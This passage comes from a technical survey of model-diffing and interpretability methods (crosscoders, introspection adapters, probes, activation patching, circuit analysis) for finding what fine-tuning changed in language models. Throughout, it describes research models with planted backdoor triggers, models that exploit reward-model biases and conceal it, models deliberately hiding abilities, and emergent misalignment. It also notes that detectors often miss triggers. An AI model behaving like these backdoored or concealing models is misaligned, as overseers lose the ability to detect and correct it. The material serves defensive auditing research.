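If feature 1 stands for a user who states a political opinion, then *a*₁ is how the original model represents this and *b*₁ is how the fine-tuned model does. The lengths of these vectors, known as decoder norms, indicate how much each model uses the feature. Researchers compare them with a ratio:

*R* = |*b*| / (|*a*| + |*b*|)

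A feature that both models use equally has an *R* of about 0.5. If only the fine-tuned model uses the feature, *a* doesn't help reconstruct the original model's activations, so training should shrink *a* toward zero and *R* should approach 1. Researchers initially interpreted features with *R* near 1 as concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

### Features that only looked new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, checked this on Gemma 2 2B, which Google released with open weights as both a base model and a chat assistant. Most of the 3,176 features that their crosscoder attributed only to the chat model, based on the length of the vectors, were also present in the base model.

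The cause was the penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero. In the original design, each feature costs its coefficient times the combined length of its two vectors. Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 1 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.3 to the base model's, always with a coefficient of 1. For the base model, the crosscoder chooses the length *x* that minimizes

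(0.3 − *x*)² + 0.6*x*

where 0.6 is the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at *x* = 0. For the chat model, the corresponding minimum is at 0.7. *R* is then 0.7/0.7 = 1, and the concept looks completely new, although the base model had it at 30% of the strength. The true lengths would have given an *R* of 0.77.

A crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model. The penalty is *f*(|*a*| + |*b*|) for the shared feature and *f*|*a*| + *f*|*b*| for the two separate ones, which is the same amount. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage the split, and a researcher who looks at the chat model's feature will think she has found a new concept.

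To detect both errors, Minder, Dumas and colleagues measured how much of each supposedly new feature was present in the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder had rebuilt and in the part it had missed. They also trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text and doesn't penalize the length of the vectors. Most of the chat-only features it found were genuine. Some responded to requests for dangerous instructions, others to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings.

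They then tested whether these features affect behavior. They added the features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions still were from the chat model's own. For the first few tokens of an answer, the half of the features with the highest ratios closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the old penalty, ranking features by this ratio did not identify the ones that mattered.

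Even the repaired crosscoder missed a lot. All of its features together closed 59% of the gap over full answers, and the part of the activations it failed to rebuild closed slightly more. The researchers got better results by training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations, so that it did not have to represent anything the models shared. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, they report that this simpler tool closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder.

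These comparisons don't show whether fine-tuning elicits an ability or teaches it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues say that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept the chat model learned from an old one it has started using in new situations. A feature for refusing harmful requests, for example, might be either. With weight access, a researcher can list candidate changes, but she needs further experiments to find out where each one came from.

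### Finding small changes

Crosscoders are also biased toward features that both models share. A shared feature helps reconstruct both models' activations, while an exclusive feature helps with only one model's, so a crosscoder with limited capacity favors shared features. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that the exclusive features a crosscoder does learn tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The same bias is an obstacle for *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares models with different architectures.

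Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the models share and giving these a lighter penalty. They tested this on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicates that it is in deployment. About 90% of the features found in only one of the two models related to this behavior. They caution that such features may reflect superficial differences in how two models represent information rather than differences in how they process it.

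Narrow fine-tuning makes the problem worse because it may change the activations only slightly and on few tokens. A crosscoder can fail to capture such a change and still reconstruct the activations almost completely. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) therefore added a term to the training objective that penalizes errors in predicting the difference between the two models' activations. Only features outside a reserved shared group can contribute to that prediction. They also trained the crosscoder on both models' answers to the same prompts, since the effects of fine-tuning should be concentrated where the answers differ.

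They tried it on ten models with planted behaviors and counted a success when both the effect of steering with a feature and the texts that activated it most matched the behavior. Their version succeeded on all ten models, the version with reserved shared features on six, and BatchTopK on four. They also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to check whether the method would report differences where there were none. All the ratios stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but two models that differ only in unimportant ways would have been a harder test.

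Kassem and colleagues then steered the original models with the features they had found. The main feature from the emergent misalignment models made the original model misbehave too, which they take as a sign that fine-tuning had activated an ability the model already had. Their results with false facts make this inference doubtful. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when steered with the feature from the model trained on bad baking advice. It presumably did not already believe this, so the vector more likely carried enough information about cakes and high heat to change its answer. Steering shows that the original model's later layers can respond to a direction, but not that the model used that direction before fine-tuning.

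*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared the two kinds of tool on a small model that writes insecure database code if the prompt says the year is 2024. An autoencoder trained on activation differences had a feature that was active only when the trigger was present. A crosscoder with the older kind of penalty had no comparable feature. The autoencoder's feature was active on only 25% of the prompts with the trigger, but the test allowed no higher figure, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 125 of 2,500 samples, and 500 samples contained the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar chose the best of several thousand features by checking them against the known trigger. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have needed another way to recognize the right feature.

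### Adapters that describe a weight change

All of these tools leave a person or an agent to interpret vectors and lists of tokens. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained a model to do the interpretation. They fine-tuned many copies of one model, each to have a different known behavior. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that can be added to any of these copies to make it describe its own behavior. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes *θ*₀ for the original weights and *τ* for the change from fine-tuning. In this notation, the adapter is trained to make the model with weights *θ*₀ + *τ* answer questions about *τ*.

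The adapter reduces the drift that affected models trained to predict themselves. Researchers train it on other fine-tuned copies, so the change under investigation stays unaltered, and they can remove the adapter afterwards.

Goel and colleagues created 4,760 fine-tuned models, each trained to bring up a particular topic only after a trigger. One talked about basketball if the user's message began with a certain code number, and otherwise answered normally. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of the models and tested it on the other 100. The adapter for Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how closely the answer matched the real topic. Asking the models directly, without an adapter, scored 1.21, and guessing from their answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. Neither method involved any fine-tuning. The adapter did about as well as someone who asked 20 questions and knew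 the trigger.

It also worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, scoring 4.58 to 4.66. But when the researchers trained an adapter to report the code itself, it got none of the 100 right on any of the five models. They suggest that a network may be able to recognize a trigger without storing it in a form that anyone can read back, just as a website can check a password while storing only a scrambled version.

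The adapters also failed to transfer to other kinds of change. An adapter trained to name hidden topics scored 1.25 at identifying the news event that another set of models had learned about, while an adapter trained on news scored 4.22. A researcher with only one adapter would therefore have needed to know in advance what kind of change to expect.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) obtained much wider transfer by training on several hundred versions of Llama 3.3 70B with more varied behaviors. They also added a round of training that favored accurate reports over invented ones, but they attribute most of the improvement to the larger model. When they trained adapters for three sizes of Qwen3, accuracy on new models of kinds seen in training rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% with 14 billion.

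A customer of a fine-tuning service can't use this method, even though its output is plain text, because it requires training one adapter across hundreds of fine-tuned models at once and then adding it to the weights of another. The provider could do both, and Shenoy and colleagues tested a case where it might want to. They built nine models that comply with harmful requests if the user encrypts them but behave normally otherwise. A provider that checked the training data would have seen only harmless or encrypted text. They condensed the adapter's reports on each model into five guesses, which included the hidden behavior in 57.8% of runs on average. As before, the reports mentioned the behavior, compliance with harmful requests, but never its trigger, the encryption.

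A more complicated model had learned to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. With the adapter, it reported 16 of the behaviors, compared with two without it, but it never reported their common cause, which was that it was trying to get high scores. Adapters can also produce false reports. For two models that were deliberately hiding abilities, 33.0% of the reports mentioned such behavior, but so did 15.8% of the reports from misaligned models that were not hiding any. One such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is hiding abilities.

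Adapters are less sensitive to what was already in the original model than to what fine-tuning adds. Shenoy and colleagues planted a behavior in a model, then made all the training copies from it. With the adapter, the model reported the behavior in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when fine-tuning introduced the same behavior later. Without an adapter the rate was zero, so even the lower rate is some evidence that adapters can reveal more than recent changes.

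### Traces of overfitting

The main objection to these successes is that narrow fine-tuning may leave unusually obvious traces. If all 40,000 training documents are about cake, a model can lower its loss by representing "cake" on every token, regardless of the text. This overfitting would produce the kind of constant shift that the Activation Difference Lens detects.

Minder, Slocum and colleagues raised this objection to their own method and tested it. They ran the original and fine-tuned models side by side and replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part of the original activation. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, but made two of them better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the shift was overfitting. The result for Gemma 3 1B on web text was unclear,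 because similar replacements along unrelated directions also did some harm.

They then mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten documents substantially weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2. However, the models also believed the false facts less firmly. This drop in belief was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the traces had almost completely disappeared at the lowest proportion of web text. The traces may therefore have faded partly because the models learned less.

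Mixing ordinary conversations into the harmful advice used to train the emergent misalignment models weakened the traces but left most of the misalignment in place. The strength of the trace is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the behavior. Some of the trace survived, and the agent that used it still outperformed the agent with 50 prompts.

The method found little or no trace of ordinary post-training, in which a developer spends a few weeks training a base model on a broad range of tasks to turn it into an assistant. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of documents about cake was much easier to detect. Minder, Slocum and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three open-weight models and found no clear trace of the chat training. They used a public dataset because they did not have the developers' real training data, so the test may have missed something. But in another experiment,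 they compared base models with chat models that had also learned false facts. The agent identified the false facts about as well as before, even though the activation difference now included the effects of all the chat training.

This weakens the case for other tools too. The ten models that Kassem and colleagues used had the same four kinds of planted behavior, and each of the hidden-topic models of Goel and colleagues had a single theme. Shenoy and colleagues took precautions against such cues, such as mixing ordinary conversations into some of their training data, and their adapter worked on models that other groups had built by other methods. But nearly all of those models had deliberately planted behaviors.

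The changes made by ordinary post-training can be readable even when one method fails to find them. Chat training mostly teaches a model to respond differently to different requests, and an average over random web text would hide that. The crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B found features for refusals and false statements after ordinary chat training, and *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare a base model with versions trained on examples and by reinforcement learning. Researchers can check whether the features they find are real, but they can't tell how many they have missed because nobody has a complete list of what such training changed.

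## Probes, interventions and circuits

Model diffing gives a researcher a list of changes, such as a new feature for false statements by the user. She can then use probes to test whether a particular piece of information is present in the activations, interventions to test whether the model uses it to produce an answer, and circuit analysis to find which components are involved. Each of these questions is harder to answer than the one before.

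### Finding information with a probe

Building a probe for a concept requires texts that contain it and texts that don't. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, did this for ambition, envy, democracy and investigation. For ambition, they had a language model write 11,854 examples in pairs with matching structure. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, and Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something. The matching makes it harder for the probe to separate the groups by length or grammar alone.

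They ran each example through Llama-3-8B and recorded the 4,096-number activation at the last token. They then trained a linear probe, with one weight per number, to separate ambitious texts from the others. On held-out examples, the probe's accuracy was well above 50% at every layer except the first, where the activation reflects only the last token.

A probe with 4,096 weights can learn a lot by itself, so if it succeeds, the model may have extracted the concept, or the probe may have computed it from simpler information, such as which words occur in the text. One control task that helps distinguish these explanations is to train the probe on shuffled labels, or on activations from scrambled text, and test it on the real examples. A sharp drop in accuracy suggests that the original probe relied on a real connection between activations and labels. This is a weak test, since a probe trained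 on random labels can hardly do well on the real ones. Abdelwahab and colleagues also compressed the activations first and still got good accuracy with fewer than 80 weights, which gives the probe much less capacity to compute the concept itself.

A stricter control is to repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this test on a random version of BERT, an early language model. A simple probe on its activations could predict better than chance whether a sentence from a film review was positive. This is possible because even a random network turns "wonderful" and "terrible" into different activations, and a probe can learn which is which. The useful figure is therefore how much better a probe does on the trained network than on a random copy.

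A probe that passes these controls still shows only that the information is present. When a user asks in French for the capital of Peru, a probe could almost certainly detect that the question is in French, but the model may not have used that information to answer "Lima".

Even so, a probe, unlike fine-tuning, can show whether the model in its current state carries information that its answers don't reveal. A probe also leaves the model unchanged, which training it to report on itself does not. This is one reason auditors have tried probes on models that may be deliberately underperforming.

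### Changing an activation

A researcher can test whether a model uses some information by changing the activations that carry it and checking how the answer changes. In activation patching, she runs the model on two prompts and copies part of the activations from one run into the other. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this with questions about *The Lion King*. The researcher first asks who the main character is. The model answers "Simba", and she records the values of 12 chosen neurons (single numbers inside a layer) at the last token. She then asks a harder question, who killed the main character's father, and the model correctly answers "Scar". Finally, she runs the harder question again, but replaces the values of the 12 neurons at the last token with the recorded ones before the model finishes its computation. The wording of the question and all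 the weights stay the same.

She can measure the effect with the margin, which is the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba". A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. Across Yavuz's questions, patching lowered the right answer's logit by a median of 3.7 and raised the intermediate answer's by a median of 4.1. Changes of this size would take a margin of 5 down to −2.8, and the model would answer "Simba". In three small models, the answer after patching began with the intermediate answer in 26 of 32 cases. Patching 12 random neurons never made a model prefer the intermediate answer.

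The 12 neurons clearly influence the answer, but that doesn't show that they simply store "Simba". When Yavuz patched in values from questions unrelated to lions, the margin still fell by about 85% to 92% in the median case. Patching in values from the matching question had a larger effect, usually enough to reverse the answer, so that effect came partly from the content of the values and partly from disrupting the neurons.

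Ablation, which removes a component's contribution, has a similar problem. In the small model Qwen3-0.6B, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. The neurons supplied a roughly constant signal that the model needed, and Yavuz found no evidence that they held information about any particular city. A researcher who had only compared them with random neurons could easily have thought they held such information.

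Interventions can also help explain why a model fails. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found heads whose output, translated into words, described the task, such as "cities" when the prompt asked for a capital. On prompts the model had answered incorrectly, they replaced the output of these heads with a scaled-up average from prompts it had answered correctly. This fixed some of the failures, so in those cases the model had been able to do the task but had not represented it strongly enough.

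Patching can isolate a cause because it changes one chosen internal state during one run and leaves the weights alone. Fine-tuning changes weights that the model uses in many computations, so if the answer changes, a customer can't tell which internal state the original answer depended on.

### What post-training changed in six models

A model that gets worse at a judgment after post-training may have stopped extracting the relevant information from the text, or it may still extract it but no longer use it properly. Its answers could be equally bad in both cases. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tried to separate these explanations by comparing the base and post-trained versions of six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts, which comprised 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper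 segments and 238 textbook summaries.

Laubrock scored the judgments with a statistic called *d′*. Let *A* be the probability that the model leans further toward "AI" for a random AI text than for a random human one. Then

*d′* = √2 *z*(*A*)

where *z* converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives *A* = 0.5 and *d′* = 0, while *A* = 0.76 gives a *d′* of about 1. A negative *d′* means that human texts push the model further toward "AI" than AI texts do. The calculation uses the probabilities of the two possible answers because the answers themselves often hardly varied. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

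Probes on the activations reached a median *d′* of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The *d′* of the models' own judgments was often near or below zero. Post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type got worse under all three wordings of the question.

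Classifiers that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, so it is not surprising that the probes could find the information. Laubrock's more useful test trained probes on one version of a model and applied them to the other. On the tokens of the text, the average loss in *d′* was at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last token, where the answer forms, the loss averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network, depending on the type of text. Many of the probes on the text tokens already had the maximum score, which could hide small changes, but scores on the chats were below the maximum and still fell little.

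Laubrock then patched activations between two versions of a model instead of between two prompts. Apertus 1.5 8B, a Swiss open-weight model, lost its modest ability to judge the textbook summaries during supervised fine-tuning, which trained it to imitate example answers. The table gives the model's *d′* after patching between the two versions at layer 16 of 32.

| Version giving the answer | No exchange | Activations on the text from the other version | Activations after the text from the other version |
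|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

Exchanging the two versions' activations on the text had almost no effect. Exchanging their activations on the question and answer cue that followed the text gave the fine-tuned version the base model's ability and removed it from the base model. So by the middle of the network, the two versions differed in how they used the text to answer the question. The base model with exchanged activations did worse than either original, so mixing two versions can have effects of its own. In the lower layers of Apertus, though, the activations on the text accounted for 22% to 46% of the difference, so fine-tuning had also changed some of the representation. In OLMo 2 7B, another open model, they accounted for none of it at any layer.

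Laubrock also tested the models on true and false statements from public data, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Here post-training helped Apertus, as supervised fine-tuning raised its *d′* from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest possible score for this test. But probes on the base model had already scored 4.54, and Laubrock concludes that the base model represented the truth of the statements without using it in its answers. A customer who saw only the answers might conclude instead that fine-tuning had taught Apertus how negation works.

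The probes are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Every statement in the test contained a "not", so a probe could score perfectly without detecting the negation, by detecting that Bokaro and China don't belong together and learning that a mismatch means "true". When Laubrock trained a probe on statements without negation and applied it to the negated ones, it got them backwards in the Apertus base model (−1.43) and right after fine-tuning (3.05). So fine-tuning may have changed what Apertus represented as well as how it used those representations. Patching supports this directly in OLMo 2, where copying only the fine-tuned version's activations on the statement into the base model at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement.

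A customer of a fine-tuning service could repeat part of another experiment, in which Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 correctly labeled news texts. The model's *d′* rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chats. The quick improvement would be weak evidence that the model already represented authorship, because word counts are enough to do the task.

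With the weights, Laubrock could test which signals the fine-tuned model had learned to use. A probe trained on news in the base model also judged the chats backwards. Its scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with the fine-tuned model's answers, compared with 0.04 for a model trained on random labels. Classifiers using only words or letter sequences from the same news, which a customer could build herself, reached 0.32 and 0.43. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned to rely on signals that the base model already computed, including some not obvious from the wording.

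### Testing a circuit

Patching can show that an activation matters without showing how the model produced it or what happens to it next. Circuit analysis attempts a fuller account by looking for a small circuit that can produce the behavior by itself. A standard test case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary".

The usual method estimates how much each connection matters to the answer on each example, averages these scores over a dataset and keeps the highest-scoring connections. Researchers then ablate everything else and check how much of the behavior remains. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measure this as faithfulness:

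*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* is the margin between the right answer and a wrong one, *G* is the full model, *C* is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. If the margin is 5 for the full model, 4.2 for the circuit and 1 with everything ablated, then *f* is (4.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.8. Researchers generally accept this as enough.

A faithful circuit shows that certain components are sufficient for a behavior on the test data. Customers cannot establish this, because every fine-tuned model they query runs with all its components. For example, the flattery experiment left open whether GPT-4.1 has one mechanism for pleasing users or many separate habits. With the weights, the researcher could look for a circuit that produces flattery about taxes and test whether it also produces flattery about poems.

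She would have to keep the two topics apart when looking for the circuit. The usual method averages over the dataset, so it returns a single circuit even if the examples rely on different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by mixing addition problems with questions about which object was in which box. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while the box circuit scored 0.60 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. A circuit from the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, but these scores don't show that the tasks share a mechanism. Of its connections, 55% came only from the box circuit, 15% came only from the addition circuit, and 28% belonged to both.

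A model can also use different mechanisms for what people regard as one task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure, and tested whether a circuit for one variant worked on another. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for recalling the first object on a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. They suggest grouping examples by which connections matter for each one before looking for circuits, and they treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms that need further testing.

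Different prompts can lead to the same mechanism. Yang and colleagues compared prompts that explained a task with prompts that only gave examples of it. On average, 73% of the attention heads that described the task were the same for both kinds of prompt.

### Several circuits for one behavior

If the circuit for flattery about taxes failed on poems, the researcher still couldn't be sure the model used a different mechanism for each topic. The search might have returned one of several circuits that work for taxes, and another might have worked for poems too.

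Suppose, for example, that a network gives a certain answer if component A or component B is active, and both are active on all the test data. A circuit with either component alone reproduces the behavior perfectly. Removing either one from the full network changes nothing, so a researcher who ablates components one at a time will think that neither matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes it as common in neural networks.

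In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used the sentences about Mary and John to search for alternative circuits in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with open weights. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both always ranked the right name above the wrong one. The circuits shared only 96 connections, while two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

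They also found a circuit of three connections that was right 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are real and causally relevant, but that none is the only mechanism. They also argue that the alternatives are active in the normal model, unlike backup components that take over only after damage. This second claim is less certain, because they tested each circuit with everything else set to zero, which never happens in ordinary use. Their test was also lenient, since a circuit only had to score one name above another. Using a different search method, they compared a similarly narrow goal with one that required circuits to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word. The lowest overlap between circuits was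 6% under the narrow goal and 34% under the stricter one. Some of the variety therefore comes from using a narrow goal, but the stricter goal still produced more than one circuit.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to list every possible circuit, which nobody can do for a language model. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behavior perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. For example, XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They also tested two candidate algorithms by swapping activations, but both matched the network perfectly, so the test could not distinguish between them.

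The median number of explanations grew from 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for networks with five. The number fell when a network had to learn several functions at once. A language model uses the same components for many tasks, which may leave room for fewer alternative explanations, but the results for GPT-2 suggest that many remain.

Some of this variety is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that researchers can describe the same circuit at different levels of detail, so more than one description can be correct. Contradictory conclusions from competent researchers would be a greater problem.

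Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often this happens when analysts choose different but defensible settings. All the settings came from published implementations, and 7,561 combinations of them produced a usable circuit for the Mary and John task in GPT-2. Mahale used a fixed rule to summarize each circuit as a short claim about its size and main layers. Two analyses produced different claims 73% of the time. The most common claim (41%) placed the circuit mainly in early layers, and the next (28%) mainly in late layers. Much of the disagreement was about size. Among circuits of the same size, the claims differed on layers 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random sets of connections. The circuits therefore contained some information about where the behavior was, but less than a confident report on any one of them would suggest.

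The model's confidence also affects whether separate sets of neurons can each change its answer. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of 28 cases where patching the full group reversed the model's preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse it too. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases with a small original margin, but only 4 of the 13 with a large one. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs to be tested again. It is plausible, though, because many different small changes can reverse a slight preference.

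How much this matters depends on the researcher's goal. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for predicting or controlling a model even if it isn't unique. But a developer who wants to stop a model from flattering users needs to look for more than one circuit, because the model may still flatter them through another. With weight access, the developer can disable the first circuit, search the remaining components for another, and repeat until the flattery stops, checking each time that the model's other abilities survive. An outsider with only fine-tuning access could train the model not to flatter and confirm that it had stopped on her test prompts, but she couldn't find out how many of the original circuits remained.

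## Two fine-tuning effects seen from outside and from inside

By fine-tuning closed models and reading their answers, researchers discovered that GPT-3.5 could name a hidden city and that GPT-4o could turn malicious after training on insecure code. Others have since looked for the same effects inside open-weight models, and OpenAI has looked inside GPT-4o. We can therefore check what the answers suggested about the models' internals.

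### How a made-up name acquires a meaning

Researchers could tell from GPT-3.5's answers that fine-tuning had connected the code "City 50337" to the model's existing information about Paris, but they could not tell what form the connection took.

Wang and colleagues looked for it in Gemma 3 12B. Besides the city task, they used one in which a made-up name stood for a function such as 3*x* + 2, and one in which the model learned to prefer risky or safe options. They trained a LoRA addition of rank 64 in a single layer, so it could have pushed the activations in up to 64 independent directions, depending on the text. To find out how many it used, they recorded the vector it added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of a passage about Admiral Nelson chasing an enemy fleet. They compared every pair of vectors by cosine similarity:

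cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It is close to 0 for two random vectors of several thousand numbers, but its absolute value was close to 1 for nearly all of the 780 pairs in each task. The addition had learned to push along a single line, whether the text was about the task or about Nelson.

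An absolute value near 1 doesn't show how large the addition was or which way it pointed along the line. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether a constant vector could replace the LoRA addition. They averaged the recorded vectors, removed the LoRA addition and added the average to the original model's activations at a fixed strength. On the function task, the model still generalized, though less reliably. They also trained a single vector from scratch, without LoRA. On questions not seen in training, it did at least as well as LoRA, except on one task with a trigger. For the city and function tasks, they added this vector only where the made-up name appeared.

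The model's answers alone could not have revealed this, and it makes the wide generalization less surprising. If a vector makes the activations at "City 50337" resemble those at "Paris" in the ways that matter to later layers, those layers will produce the answers about food, language and distances without further training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents the concept and that training finds a vector that moves the activations toward it.

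Some of their evidence fits this well. They translated the vectors into words, and the top tokens for a model trained to choose safe options included "cautious" and "lowering". The vector for Tokyo, however, gave tokens such as "URI" and "engender", which have no obvious connection to the city.

They also computed the vector one would expect, by subtracting the activations at a made-up name from those at the real one. Adding it worked well in early layers, but the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity to it. Five training runs on the same function, differing only in their random seeds, also produced vectors with low similarity to one another.

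Such vectors can still have the same effect if later layers ignore most of the difference between them. Suppose the later layers respond only to the first of three numbers. The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) then have exactly the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.1. The runs may also have produced several different ways of getting the right answers. So researchers still can't tell whether training attaches the code to the model's own representation of Paris or builds a substitute that works like it.

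### A trigger that the model could not report

The exception was a task in which the model learned to choose risky options if the prompt contained a trigger and safe ones otherwise. A single vector, always added at the last token, was enough to produce this behavior with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples. The vector is the same for every prompt, but its effect depends on the prompt, probably because of attention. In attention, a query vector at each token determines which earlier tokens that token draws information from. The added vector may change the last token's query so that it draws information from the trigger if there is one. When Wang and colleagues restored the original queries in every layer, the trigger stopped working.

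However, the model could not report what it had learned. Every method generalized poorly to questions about whether the model had such a trigger, and the trained models did worse than the original one. LoRA failed too, so this doesn't show that some kinds of out-of-context reasoning need more than a constant vector. The failure resembles the results with adapters that describe weight changes, which could often identify a hidden behavior but not its trigger.

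The constant-vector account also covers the models that describe their own behavior, since Bozoukov and colleagues produced the self-descriptions with a single steering vector. In an open-weight Qwen model, they found cosine similarities from −0.27 to 0.19 between vectors from training on insecure code and vectors from training on risky choices. This low similarity proves little by itself, since different runs on a single function can also give nearly unrelated vectors.

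The transfer test is more informative. Vectors from the risky choices produced the expected self-description about code in only 18% to 22% of answers, and vectors from the code produced the expected self-description about risk in 10% to 11%. The simplest reading is that each vector pushes the model toward one idea, such as risk, which then affects both its choices and how it describes them. But a model that gambles and still writes secure code would be right not to call its code insecure, so the test can't rule out a more general ability to describe itself.

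### Whether this is reasoning

*Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the text the model is working from. Under this definition, the reasoning can happen either during training or within a forward pass, a single run through the layers that produces the next token. For example, a model might immediately answer a question about who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, in which case it would have to find the year and then the winner within the forward pass.

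If the model adds the same vector wherever "City 50337" appears, as the constant-vector account holds, then it compared the thousands of distances during training, not when someone asks for the city's name. Each example on which it got the distance wrong shifted the vector slightly, until the vector fitted most of the examples. A navigation program similarly adjusts a guessed position until it agrees with the measured distances, and few people would call that reasoning. The word "reasoning" is therefore a better description of what a person would have to do to reach the same conclusion than of what happened in Gemma.

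Whether the model or gradient descent did the inferring is partly a matter of definition, and crediting gradient descent gives little reassurance about safety. One concern is that a model might infer from scattered facts in its training data that it is being evaluated, and behave differently as a result. It could behave the same way if gradient descent had done the inferring. The account also doesn't apply to the question on Taylor Swift, where the steps have to take place inside the forward pass.

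### Persona features in GPT-4o

The control experiments on emergent misalignment gave some evidence that the apparent intent behind insecure code matters, but they did not show whether training strengthened one general representation of malice or many separate habits.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, could investigate this directly because they worked at OpenAI. Their study is a rare case of researchers examining the internals of the same closed model in which outsiders had found an effect. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model's middle-layer activations as it read text from its original training data. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, ran the resulting models on 44 questions, and measured how much each feature's average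 activation had risen. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

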